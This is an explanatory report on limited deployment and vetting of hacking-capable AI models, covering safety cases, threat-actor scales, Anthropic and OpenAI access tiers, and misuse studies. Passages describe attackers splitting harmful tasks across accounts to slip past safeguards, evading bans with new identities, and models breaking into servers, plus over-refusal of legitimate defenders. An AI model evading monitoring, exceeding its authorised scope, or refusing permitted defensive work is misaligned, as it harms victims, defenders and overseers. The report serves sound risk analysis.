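# Which threat actors and risks limited AI deployment screens out

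## What is limited deployment, and which dangers could it reduce?

Limited deployment means making an AI model available only to the developer's own staff or to outside users the developer has approved. With most commercial models, a company runs the model on its own servers, and anyone who opens an account can send it requests. A company that limits deployment vets applicants before granting access, by checking who they are, what they will use the model for and how well they secure it.

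Some models can now find and exploit weaknesses in software, an ability that helps both a hospital's security team and a gang trying to extort the hospital. If the developer can give the model to the security team and withhold it from the gang, the developer lowers the risk and keeps much of the benefit. How far the risk falls depends on what the gang could do without the model, whether it can get access despite the restrictions, and how much of the danger comes from malicious users.

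### Why developers limit access

Engineers in safety-critical industries often have to argue in writing that a system is safe before it goes into service. This document is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety cases increasingly feature in AI developers' own policies.

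Such a case for an AI model typically rests on one of three arguments, set out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). An inability argument is that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. A control argument is that the model has such capabilities, but filters, monitoring and other measures would prevent the harm. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions.

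Inability is the simplest of these arguments to make, since a developer can test a model on dangerous tasks and point to its failures. It is also the one that weakens as models improve. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the company's warning that ruling out the next level of capability "may soon be difficult or impossible". The acknowledgement is weaker than a finding that the model would help, but a safety case needs positive evidence that it could not. Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but a model's failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

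Control arguments have a related weakness. They use the best attack from a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, as an upper bound on what the model could do. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which concerns models that manipulate people, argues that this bound becomes hard to defend once a model's abilities are comparable to those of human experts. For misuse by outsiders, the difficulty is more practical, because developers must build the filters first. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was offering Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to partners in its Project Glasswing because it still had to develop safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs (Willison, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026).

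That leaves alignment, which few researchers are ready to rely on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) agrees with earlier work that assumes, as a precaution, that the model is misaligned and makes no argument that relies on alignment. Stelling and colleagues graded the safety policies of twelve companies and found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". The companies mostly described open research directions instead of such measures.

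Limited deployment can get around the problem because a safety case always concerns a given context, which the developer can change. The developer then only has to argue that the model is safe with the people on a list, rather than with anyone. This is easier to argue, as long as the danger depends on who has access to the model.

### Degrees of access

Zhang describes a spectrum of access from systems reserved for a company's internal use, through hosted services, to full public release. Limited deployment covers the first three of the five positions relevant here.

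| Degree of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | The developer's own people, for training, testing and research | Watch, restrict or stop all use |
| Named partners | Organisations that the developer selects | Monitor use, change filters, end a partner's access |
| Verified professionals | People or firms that apply and pass vetting | The same, across many more accounts |
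| General access with safeguards | Anyone who opens an account | Refuse or filter requests, monitor use, close accounts |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing that reaches copies already downloaded |

The biggest change in the developer's control comes at the last row, open release. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer. In the earlier rows, a developer can revoke a user's account or shut down the model if it has misjudged either. After an open release, users can remove the safeguards and share altered copies, and nobody can recall them. Someone who steals the weights of a staff-only model gets much the same freedom, so the developer keeps the control described in the upper rows only while the weights are secure.

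Developers base these degrees on their test results. In the published policies that Zhang surveyed, a model that crosses a lower threshold of dangerous capability may be released only to verified users, and one that crosses a higher threshold may not be released to the public at all.

### Three kinds of risk

Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as when a criminal uses it to write code for an attack on a bank. Misalignment risk is the risk of harm from a model pursuing something that neither its developer nor its user intended. Accident risk is the risk of harm that nobody sought, caused by error, misconfiguration or misunderstood instructions.

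Misuse is fairly easy to tell from misalignment and accident, because somebody wanted the harm. Those two are much harder to tell from each other, and real incidents often mix them. Suppose an engineer sets up a hacking exercise for a model and mistakenly leaves the test network connected to the internet. The model, trying to complete the exercise, breaks into a stranger's server. The open connection is an accident. The decision to break in may be misalignment, or the model may have mistaken the server for part of the exercise, in which case it misunderstood its instructions. Closing the connection would have prevented this break-in but would not have changed the model's disposition.

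Vetting most directly addresses misuse, because it sorts people by whether they seem likely to do harm. How well it works depends on who is being vetted.

### Who might misuse a model

A threat actor is a person or group that might deliberately use a model, or steal it, to cause harm. The most widely used scale for ranking such actors comes from the American research institute RAND, whose *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) divides attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, which give each category a rough upper limit.

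| Category | People | Time | Budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
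| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, a handful of times |

The categories describe operations, so one group can fall into several categories. When a capable gang attacks at random, for example, that operation counts as OC2. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

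Insiders don't fit the ladder well. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and help than a crime syndicate, but the two share a rung because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The researcher's advantage is legitimate access, which the table has no column for.

RAND acknowledges that its single scale combines several different things (funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and prior access), and it defended this simplification as a basis for rough comparison. It built the scale only for the theft of model weights, and the budgets are what an attacker would spend on breaking in. Applying for an account under a false name presumably costs much less, so the scale is a better guide to an attacker's strength than to the cost of getting past vetting.

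Zhang takes the single scale apart again. His taxonomy, which covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rates a threat actor separately on six attributes:

- technical sophistication, meaning skill with AI systems themselves, from writing prompts to altering a model's weights;
- prior domain knowledge, meaning expertise in the harmful field that the actor has without AI;
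- organisational capacity, from a lone individual to an institution of a hundred people or more;
- operational infrastructure, the equipment and facilities already at hand;
- financial capacity, which governs what the actor could still buy;
- time horizon, from under a day to more than six months.

Zhang's example of a radicalised graduate researcher shows this gain. The researcher works alone with less than $1,000, which by budget alone is the lowest level on RAND's scale, but has graduate training in microbiology, access to a shared university laboratory and several months to spare. Zhang's other example is a criminal group of five with between $50,000 and $1 million, rented infrastructure and decent AI skills, but little knowledge of its targets and a time horizon of about a week. Either might be called a "low-resource" actor, but the researcher needs a model's help with planning and logistics,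 while the group needs it to fill gaps in its knowledge.

Lack of money is poor evidence that a threat actor is harmless. Zhang draws on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. Some harms require more money. For example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million on its sarin programme. Threat actors also vary widely in patience. Among 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, about one in five took ten days or less to plan, and a quarter took more than nine months.

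Developers' own policies are seldom this detailed. Of the twelve that Zhang examined in April 2026, Microsoft's refers to a "low-skilled actor" and Amazon's to "a non-subject matter expert", while those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no particular attacker. The start-up Magic was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. A claim that a safeguard stops low-resource actors means little unless someone specifies which resource they lack.

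### A test for each actor

For any one actor, four factors determine the misuse risk that a model adds:

misuse risk = chance of an attempt × chance of getting access × uplift × harm

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with the model than with their best alternative. In the formula, it is the increase in the chance that an attack succeeds, and harm is the damage a successful attack does. Vetting mainly reduces the second factor, the chance that people who would abuse the model get access to it, though it may also discourage some attempts.

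Some invented numbers show how the factors interact. Suppose an amateur has a 10% chance of attempting an attack this year and a 50% chance of getting the model if he tries. The model raises his chance of success by two percentage points, and a successful attack would cost his victims $10 million. The model therefore adds $10,000 in expected damage. Vetting that cuts his chance of access to 5% reduces that to $1,000. If a freely downloadable model would serve him almost as well, the vetted model might raise his chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point. The expected damage it adds would then be $500 without vetting and $50 with it. Vetting would keep him out just as often as before, but it would prevent only $450 in expected damage instead of $9,000.

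The result is different for a strong attacker. If the chance of an attempt and the uplift keep their original values, but the harm is $10 billion and vetting lowers the chance of access only from 90% to 85%, expected damage falls by $1 million. That is far more than in the amateur's case, but $17 million remains. The number of bad applicants a programme turns away measures neither this reduction nor the damage that remains.

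Published risk models use similar factors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage per success. It has no separate term for access, which is needed to assess what vetting achieves.

The weakest actors are presumably the easiest to exclude, but they may not always get the most uplift from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that AI raised the estimated risk in seven, but did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. There was reason to expect novices to gain more, since they may depend on the model for steps that an expert finds routine, while an expert needs only marginal help. These estimates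 are tentative and cover only cyberattacks and the AI systems of 2025, but they are reason enough to assess uplift separately for each actor.

The risk from misalignment and accidents needs a different calculation, because no one has to attempt harm and the people involved already have access. A more general formula from Murray and colleagues fits these cases. It multiplies the frequency of events that could start a harmful sequence by the probability that the sequence runs to its end and by the resulting harm. For a misaligned model, the frequency plausibly depends on how much the model runs and on what tasks, and the probability on what it can reach and how quickly somebody notices. Having fewer users may reduce the amount of use, but it doesn't make the remaining use safer, including the developer's own. Murray and colleagues designed their method for both loss of control and cyberattacks,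 but they had tested it extensively only on cyberattacks.

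## How does vetting work, and what mistakes does it make?

A developer that vets applicants cannot see what they intend, so it checks for things that tend to go with honest intentions, such as a verifiable name, an established employer and a secure account. It will therefore turn away some honest applicants who lack these and admit some attackers who have them.

### The access programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI both run access programmes for models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and on 2 June it announced about 150 more, based in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than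 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements before getting the model.

Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first offered reduced safeguards only on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into one programme with three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. Glasswing's members moved to the top tier and did not need new approval for the models they already used.

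OpenAI's scheme started as Trusted Access for Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its three levels as of May 2026: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue provides a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests, and Red provides models specially trained for cybersecurity (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, OpenAI, 2026).

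The newest of these is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November 2026 as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI rated its hacking abilities "Critical", a step above the "High" rating of its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Admission to a tier does not guarantee access to the latest model. NDTV reported that OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers first and opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all of them on the same day.

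| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
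| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, responding to incidents |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Advanced vulnerability research, testing exploits, authorised attacks |

### One application, step by step

Suppose a small penetration testing firm wants Red Team Access. Companies pay the firm to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, lists what the firm has to provide.

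Vetting starts with an identity check. The person applying shows a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks tie the account to someone the developer can later ban or report, which may deter some attackers. They don't show who will use the account later or what that person intends, and an attacker with a genuine passport passes as easily as anyone else. An individual seeking a lower tier may face few other checks. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, quotes a Daybreak Blue member, Max Justicz, who said he joined just by uploading a photo of his driver's licence.

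The firm must then show that it does this work. An established company can point to an accreditation or to a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted work order, test report or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

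An amateur with several days and $1,000, the lowest category on RAND's scale, could hardly assemble all this. An intelligence agency with a year and $10 million could presumably set up a real firm with real clients. The certificates are also ambiguous evidence, because a dangerous attacker would also have the skill they prove.

Next the firm describes its work and how it will use the model. An in-house red team, which carries out mock attacks on its own organisation, must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Approval to use the model normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems, so the penetration-testing firm needs a second approval before it can serve clients. The second approval lets the firm's staff operate the model for client work, but clients receive only the finished reports.

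Much of the vetting depends on what applicants say about their plans. Anthropic prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier, but an attacker has no reason to state it. An applicant's description of its planned use becomes more useful once the developer can compare it with what the applicant actually asks the model to do.

Account security is the fourth check. For Red Team Access, the firm attests that it has six controls, including phishing-resistant logins, organisation-managed devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. Most of these protect an honest firm from outsiders taking over its account, and don't show what the firm itself plans to do. Background checks do look at the staff, but can only find what someone has already done.

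If Anthropic approves the firm, the firm's administrator assigns seats to members of the testing team named in the application. Nobody has to apply again when someone joins that team. Anthropic vets the organisation and largely relies on it to vet the people. On Anthropic's Team plans, which qualify only for Defense Access, approval automatically extends to every user in the organisation.

Once users have access, the developer can observe their behaviour. Anthropic keeps data on how members use the model so that it can look for misuse, and by default it requires that people can review the flags its automated systems raise. Organisations exempt from data retention can still take part, which presumably leaves less to investigate afterwards. Even full records cover only what passes between the user and the model, not what the user does with an exploit on another computer.

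The records can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI illustrated its May access levels with a request to write an exploit for a published vulnerability in React, software that many websites use. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, and the version for verified defenders wrote the exploit. OpenAI then asked for a test of the exploit on a live target. The defenders' version declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tried it on a local test system. The request named a target but did not say who owned it. The same words could describe an ordinary penetration test or a crime, depending on whether the owner had given permission.

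The last control is withdrawal. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end a member's access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. A government can also force withdrawal, as when a US export control directive in June 2026 suspended all access to two Anthropic models. Withdrawal stops further use, but the user keeps any exploit the model has already produced. It also works against a malicious user only if the developer notices the misuse.

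An applicant can fail for reasons unrelated to its honesty. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* mentions an organisation's legal environment and the risks that someone could divert the model's capabilities or compel the organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest security firm might therefore pose too much risk because of its government or its clients. Excluding such a firm would be a drawback of the policy, but not necessarily a mistake in applying it.

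### What approval changes

How much a vetting decision matters depends on what the model will do only for approved users. Anthropic measured this with CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage hacking operations. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten challenges, five times each, with the safeguards set as they would be for each group of users.

| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
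|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards. The Red Team result of 34 out of 50, or 68%, is effectively the same. On these tasks, a member of that tier therefore has the model's full hacking ability.

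Anthropic said the results gave it confidence that it could share advanced cyber skills safely with more defenders. The results support the claim that the tiers differ, because the gap between 4 and 34 is large. Small differences would mean little, since five attempts at the same challenge are not five independent tests. The results don't show whether the right people are in each tier. They also leave some doubt about Defense Access, because the model may help with the early stages of an operation before a block takes effect.

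OpenAI's figures show a similar jump, but only at the upper tier. The company measured how often its models complete requests for advanced hacking help, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue makes little difference because it removes only the filters around the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol is itself trained to refuse most of these requests. The two companies' percentages are not comparable, because OpenAI measured whether a model responds, while CyScenarioBench measures whether an operation succeeds.

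Both programmes use vetting to decide who receives a model with fewer safeguards. Someone wrongly approved at the lower tier gets a model that still blocks or refuses most of the advanced work in these tests. At the upper tiers, the developer has removed most of that protection and relies mainly on monitoring and the option to withdraw access.

### A worked example of vetting errors

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 10,000 honest people and 50 attackers apply to a programme. Forty of the attackers have few resources and ten are well resourced. Vetting rejects 5% of the honest applicants, nearly all the low-resource attackers and a little over half of the well-resourced ones.

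| Applicants | Apply | Rejected | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Low-resource attackers | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Well-resourced attackers | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Vetting has kept out 45 of the 50 attackers, which is a success by one measure. It cut the proportion of users who are malicious from about one in 200 to about one in 1,900. But well-resourced attackers, who were only 20% of the attackers who applied, are 80% of those who got in.

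This matters because some attackers cause more damage than others. Suppose each low-resource attacker who gets in adds $10,000 in expected damage, and each well-resourced one adds $1 million. Admitting everyone would add $10.4 million in expected damage. Vetting reduces this to $4.01 million, a drop of only about 61%, even though it cuts the number of attackers by 90%.

Most rejected applicants are also honest (500 of 545, or 92%), even though vetting correctly admits 95% of honest applicants. Attackers are so rare among applicants that rejecting even 5% of the honest ones produces far more wrongful rejections than justified ones. A developer therefore cannot count its rejections as attacks prevented.

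Letting rejected applicants reapply helps both honest applicants and attackers. Anthropic allows them to reapply after seven days. If everyone rejected in the example applied once more and faced the same odds, only 25 honest applicants would still be rejected, but the number of attackers admitted would rise from five to about eight. In practice, the odds differ on a second attempt, because an honest firm can supply the missing document and a reviewer may recognise a suspicious applicant. However, a well-resourced attacker can also work out which document was missing.

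The table in the example counts only people who apply for access, so it leaves out anyone who steals an approved user's password or the model itself.

### The cost of excluding defenders

Developers acknowledge such errors. In an earlier version of its applicant guide, Anthropic wrote that it expected to wrongly decline some eligible applications and that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked. Defenders had complained of both problems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported high refusal rates for many defenders across the leading models.

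A refusal does the most harm during an attack. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio described such a case in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, and Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models to deal with the attack. Goller thought Daybreak Blue had solved this problem, but a defender who has to wait for approval may still get it too late. Anthropic says in its current guide that it aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, but that Red Team applications are taking longer because of high demand.

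Independent researchers have had particular trouble getting access. They cannot apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access. OpenAI told individual members that from 20 November 2026 they would need a business account to keep using Daybreak Blue through its API, the interface that lets a user's own programs call the model. They could still use it through OpenAI's coding tool without one.

The same announcement said that OpenAI would train its models on individuals' Daybreak Blue sessions, even if they had opted out of training elsewhere. These sessions can contain unfixed flaws or a client's code, and some specialists said they would leave the programme, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI then told customers they could keep opting out, The Vanguard USA reported. The episode suggests that close monitoring can drive away honest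 users who have already passed vetting.

Stricter checks might keep out people who would use their access well. Justicz, who got in with his driver's licence, runs the technology side of a robotics startup and has only a hobbyist's interest in security, so a check on his employer would have revealed little reason to admit him. Using Daybreak Blue, he found a severe vulnerability in about two hours that could have let hackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. He reported it and the maintainers fixed it. The case can also support stricter vetting, since an attacker with a driver's licence might have found the flaw and kept quiet. Fernholz grants that limiting the access of potential bad actors may be good, but also reports Justicz's complaint that OpenAI appeared to have recently made Daybreak Blue worse at finding vulnerabilities.

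These complaints reflect a broader argument that restricting a model leaves defenders more exposed if they obey the restrictions while attackers find a way round them. Attackers may get similar abilities by downloading a freely available model, stealing a restricted one or, if they are states, building their own. Fernholz reports that security professionals say they are at a disadvantage when attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

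Advocates of a strategy called differential access therefore want developers to arrange access so that defenders gain more than attackers. This means considering who could benefit from a model as well as who could misuse it. For low-risk abilities, they recommend promoting the model as widely as possible. For medium-risk abilities, they recommend identity checks and controls on what each user can do. For the most dangerous abilities, they recommend denying access by default but making exceptions for selected defenders. The right level of access also depends on how securely a defender can handle the model and how many others rely on that defender.

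The hardest case is an organisation that many people rely on but that has weak security, such as a hospital with a small IT department. It may need the model's help more than a bank does but be less able to meet the conditions for access. A vetted specialist could operate the model on the hospital's behalf, which Anthropic allows under a separate approval for work on clients' systems. The hospital can then benefit without passing the security checks itself.

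Developers answer the complaints partly by pointing to what people can do without applying. Anthropic says anyone can use its generally available models to review code, fix known problems and sort security alerts. As for the capabilities it restricts, it wrote in June 2026 that it had not yet built the safeguards it wanted before a general release, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. It is hard to stop misuse without also blocking defensive work. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks from misuse and misalignment, but considered it crucial to equip defenders before attackers use AI at scale.

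Both companies have also funded wider access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promises $35 million in credits for work on open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and critical infrastructure operators.

The reply reasonably explains why some vetting is necessary, but it also shows how many defenders were still outside the programme. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At the time, Glasswing had about 200 members. Most of the others were therefore outside because the programme had never considered them, not because they had failed a check. Expanding the programme would leave out fewer defenders but would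 also admit more attackers. If the programme in the worked example grew tenfold with the same mix of applicants and the same error rates, it would admit 95,000 honest users and 50 attackers, 40 of them well resourced.

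## Does vetting keep out malicious users with few resources?

Vetting can keep out malicious users with few resources because developers can check for a credible employer or a record of honest work. A lone amateur or small gang seldom has either, or the patience to fake one. These users may also gain the most from a capable model, because it supplies skills they would otherwise have to learn or hire. If both points hold, vetting withholds the model from the people whose ability to do harm would increase most.

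The argument is stronger for hacking than for biology. A model capable of hacking can carry out much of an attack itself, but someone who wants to grow a virus still has to do the laboratory work.

### Who would fail the checks

The upper tiers of the access programmes have requirements that take time to meet. A small firm, for instance, can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only once its business registration is a year old. In the American terrorism cases that Zhang cites, about three quarters of the plots took nine months or less to plan, so most of those plotters would have acted before a firm registered when planning began was old enough to apply. Criminals may plan over different periods, and one with money could presumably buy an existing firm, but a gang that plans a week ahead is unlikely to do so.

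The lower tiers are much easier to enter. A criminal with a genuine driver's licence could presumably get into some of them, so the remaining safeguards provide most of the protection there.

Vetting excludes people who lack credentials, but they are not always the people who lack other resources, because none of these checks directly measures money or skill. A talented, self-taught hacker who has never held a security job would probably fail them. But Zhang's radicalised graduate researcher has the background that a programme for biologists would look for.

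### Who misuses services that anyone can join

Open services give some idea of who would use a model if its developer did no vetting. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report the full study in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They compared each user's activity on the model with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

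Most of the 832 users wanted help preparing an attack, and 560 (67.3%) used the model to develop malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered.

Skill made little difference to the range of help people sought. The least skilled used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill is part of this score, but its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest.

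This fits the idea that a model makes up for missing skill, since few novices could have attempted 16 techniques unaided. But the study recorded only what people did with the model, and uplift also depends on what they could have done without it. An expert may ask for a program to save an afternoon, while a novice may ask for the same program because he could never have written it. Uplift could therefore differ greatly despite the similar counts, and the study has no comparison group to measure the difference.

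The share of users with a medium risk score or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more people of low and moderate skill using the model in live operations as well as in preparation. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The techniques changed only slightly over the year, and the median number per user was 16 in both halves, so it is hard to know how much more dangerous these users had become.

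The sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Careless users are presumably easier to catch, so amateurs may make up a larger share of the 832 than of attackers in general. The study still shows that people with little skill try to misuse open services, and that many of them ask for a wide range of help.

### Has AI closed the gap between amateurs and states?

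Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes a bolder claim, that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from hacking to biology. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) went further, saying that AI had removed the states' advantage in skill.

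In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist targeted European political parties, media outlets and the firms that supply their software. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, partly by exploiting a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, which many websites run on. In China's Hunan province, a group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. One of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. Anthropic compares such campaigns with those of a Russian espionage operator who used similar methods.

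These people seem to have been skilled already, though they lacked staff. The hacktivist had built a custom scanner to find other people's credentials. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. AI seems mainly to have saved them from having to recruit a team, so they are poor examples of a model turning novices into experts. Vetting might still have stopped them, since it requires an organisation and a history of authorised work.

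Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, are better examples. According to Anthropic, their operators often gave the model a general goal and left it to work out the details of systems they may not have understood themselves. AI agents did nearly all the work in one theft, which took login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

Anthropic qualifies the claim. It chose the most notable and novel cases, and says they are not typical misuse. The attacks mostly relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and people still chose the targets and decided how to profit. In the broader 832-account study, only about one user in fifteen had sought help with lateral movement. Some small operators can probably now run campaigns that used to take a team, but the average amateur may still be far from able to.

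The September cases also complicate the argument for restricting access. All the hacking operations used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which Anthropic sells to the general public, so keeping Mythos from these attackers would not have prevented any of the operations. Vetting can prevent only the extra harm they could have done with a restricted model, beyond what they did with public ones. That is less than the harm AI adds overall, though it may still be large for the most difficult operations.

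### No recorded misuse of the strongest models

Only one of the misuse cases in the September report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class. It was a case of distillation, and it presumably involved Fable, since Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos, which went only to approved users. This is consistent with vetting having worked, but vetting may not be the reason. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with Fable, which was on general sale, with safeguards, for part of the period. Anthropic mentions the safeguards, which it says greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks.

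There had also been little opportunity for misuse. Anthropic began offering Mythos Preview in April 2026, so it was available for at most five of the nine months that the report covers, and by June only about 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing. Suppose, for illustration, that one customer in a thousand is malicious. If Anthropic had picked 200 customers at random, with no vetting, the chance of picking no malicious ones would have been 82% (0.999^200). A clean record in such a small group is therefore weak evidence that the checks work.

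Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detects. An attacker skilled enough to pass vetting is probably better than most at making requests look like authorised work. The absence of detected cases is therefore somewhat better evidence about amateurs, whose misuse is easier to spot, than about well-resourced users.

At least one criminal, a Russian-speaking extortionist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, has sought a restricted model. GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all of which failed. The episode suggests that withholding a model can keep a determined criminal from getting it, but it did not test vetting, because GTG-50020 tried to steal access rather than apply for it. A developer could test its vetting by paying people to apply under false identities and counting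 how many got in.

### Why a ban needs an identity behind it

Vetting also gives the developer a stable identity to monitor for each user. If a user who passed vetting turns out to be malicious, the developer can exclude them.

An attacker can split a harmful task into small requests that each look innocent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that to notice the pattern, a developer has to follow one user's requests over time under a stable account. That is difficult on a service where anyone can open several accounts. In one of the September cases, an Iranian actor built surveillance software through free accounts spread across 16 organisations, each with a single operator. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work among smaller sessions.

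Bans have the same weakness. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave life scientists covert access to its models. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

Suppose a developer has a one-in-four chance each week of catching a particular malicious user, so it catches him after four weeks on average. If he can open another account the same day, he will be banned about 13 times in a year but lose almost no time. If each account requires a different passport and he has only one, he will get about four weeks of use in total. The developer is equally good at detecting misuse in both cases, but the identity check cuts his misuse over the year by more than nine-tenths.

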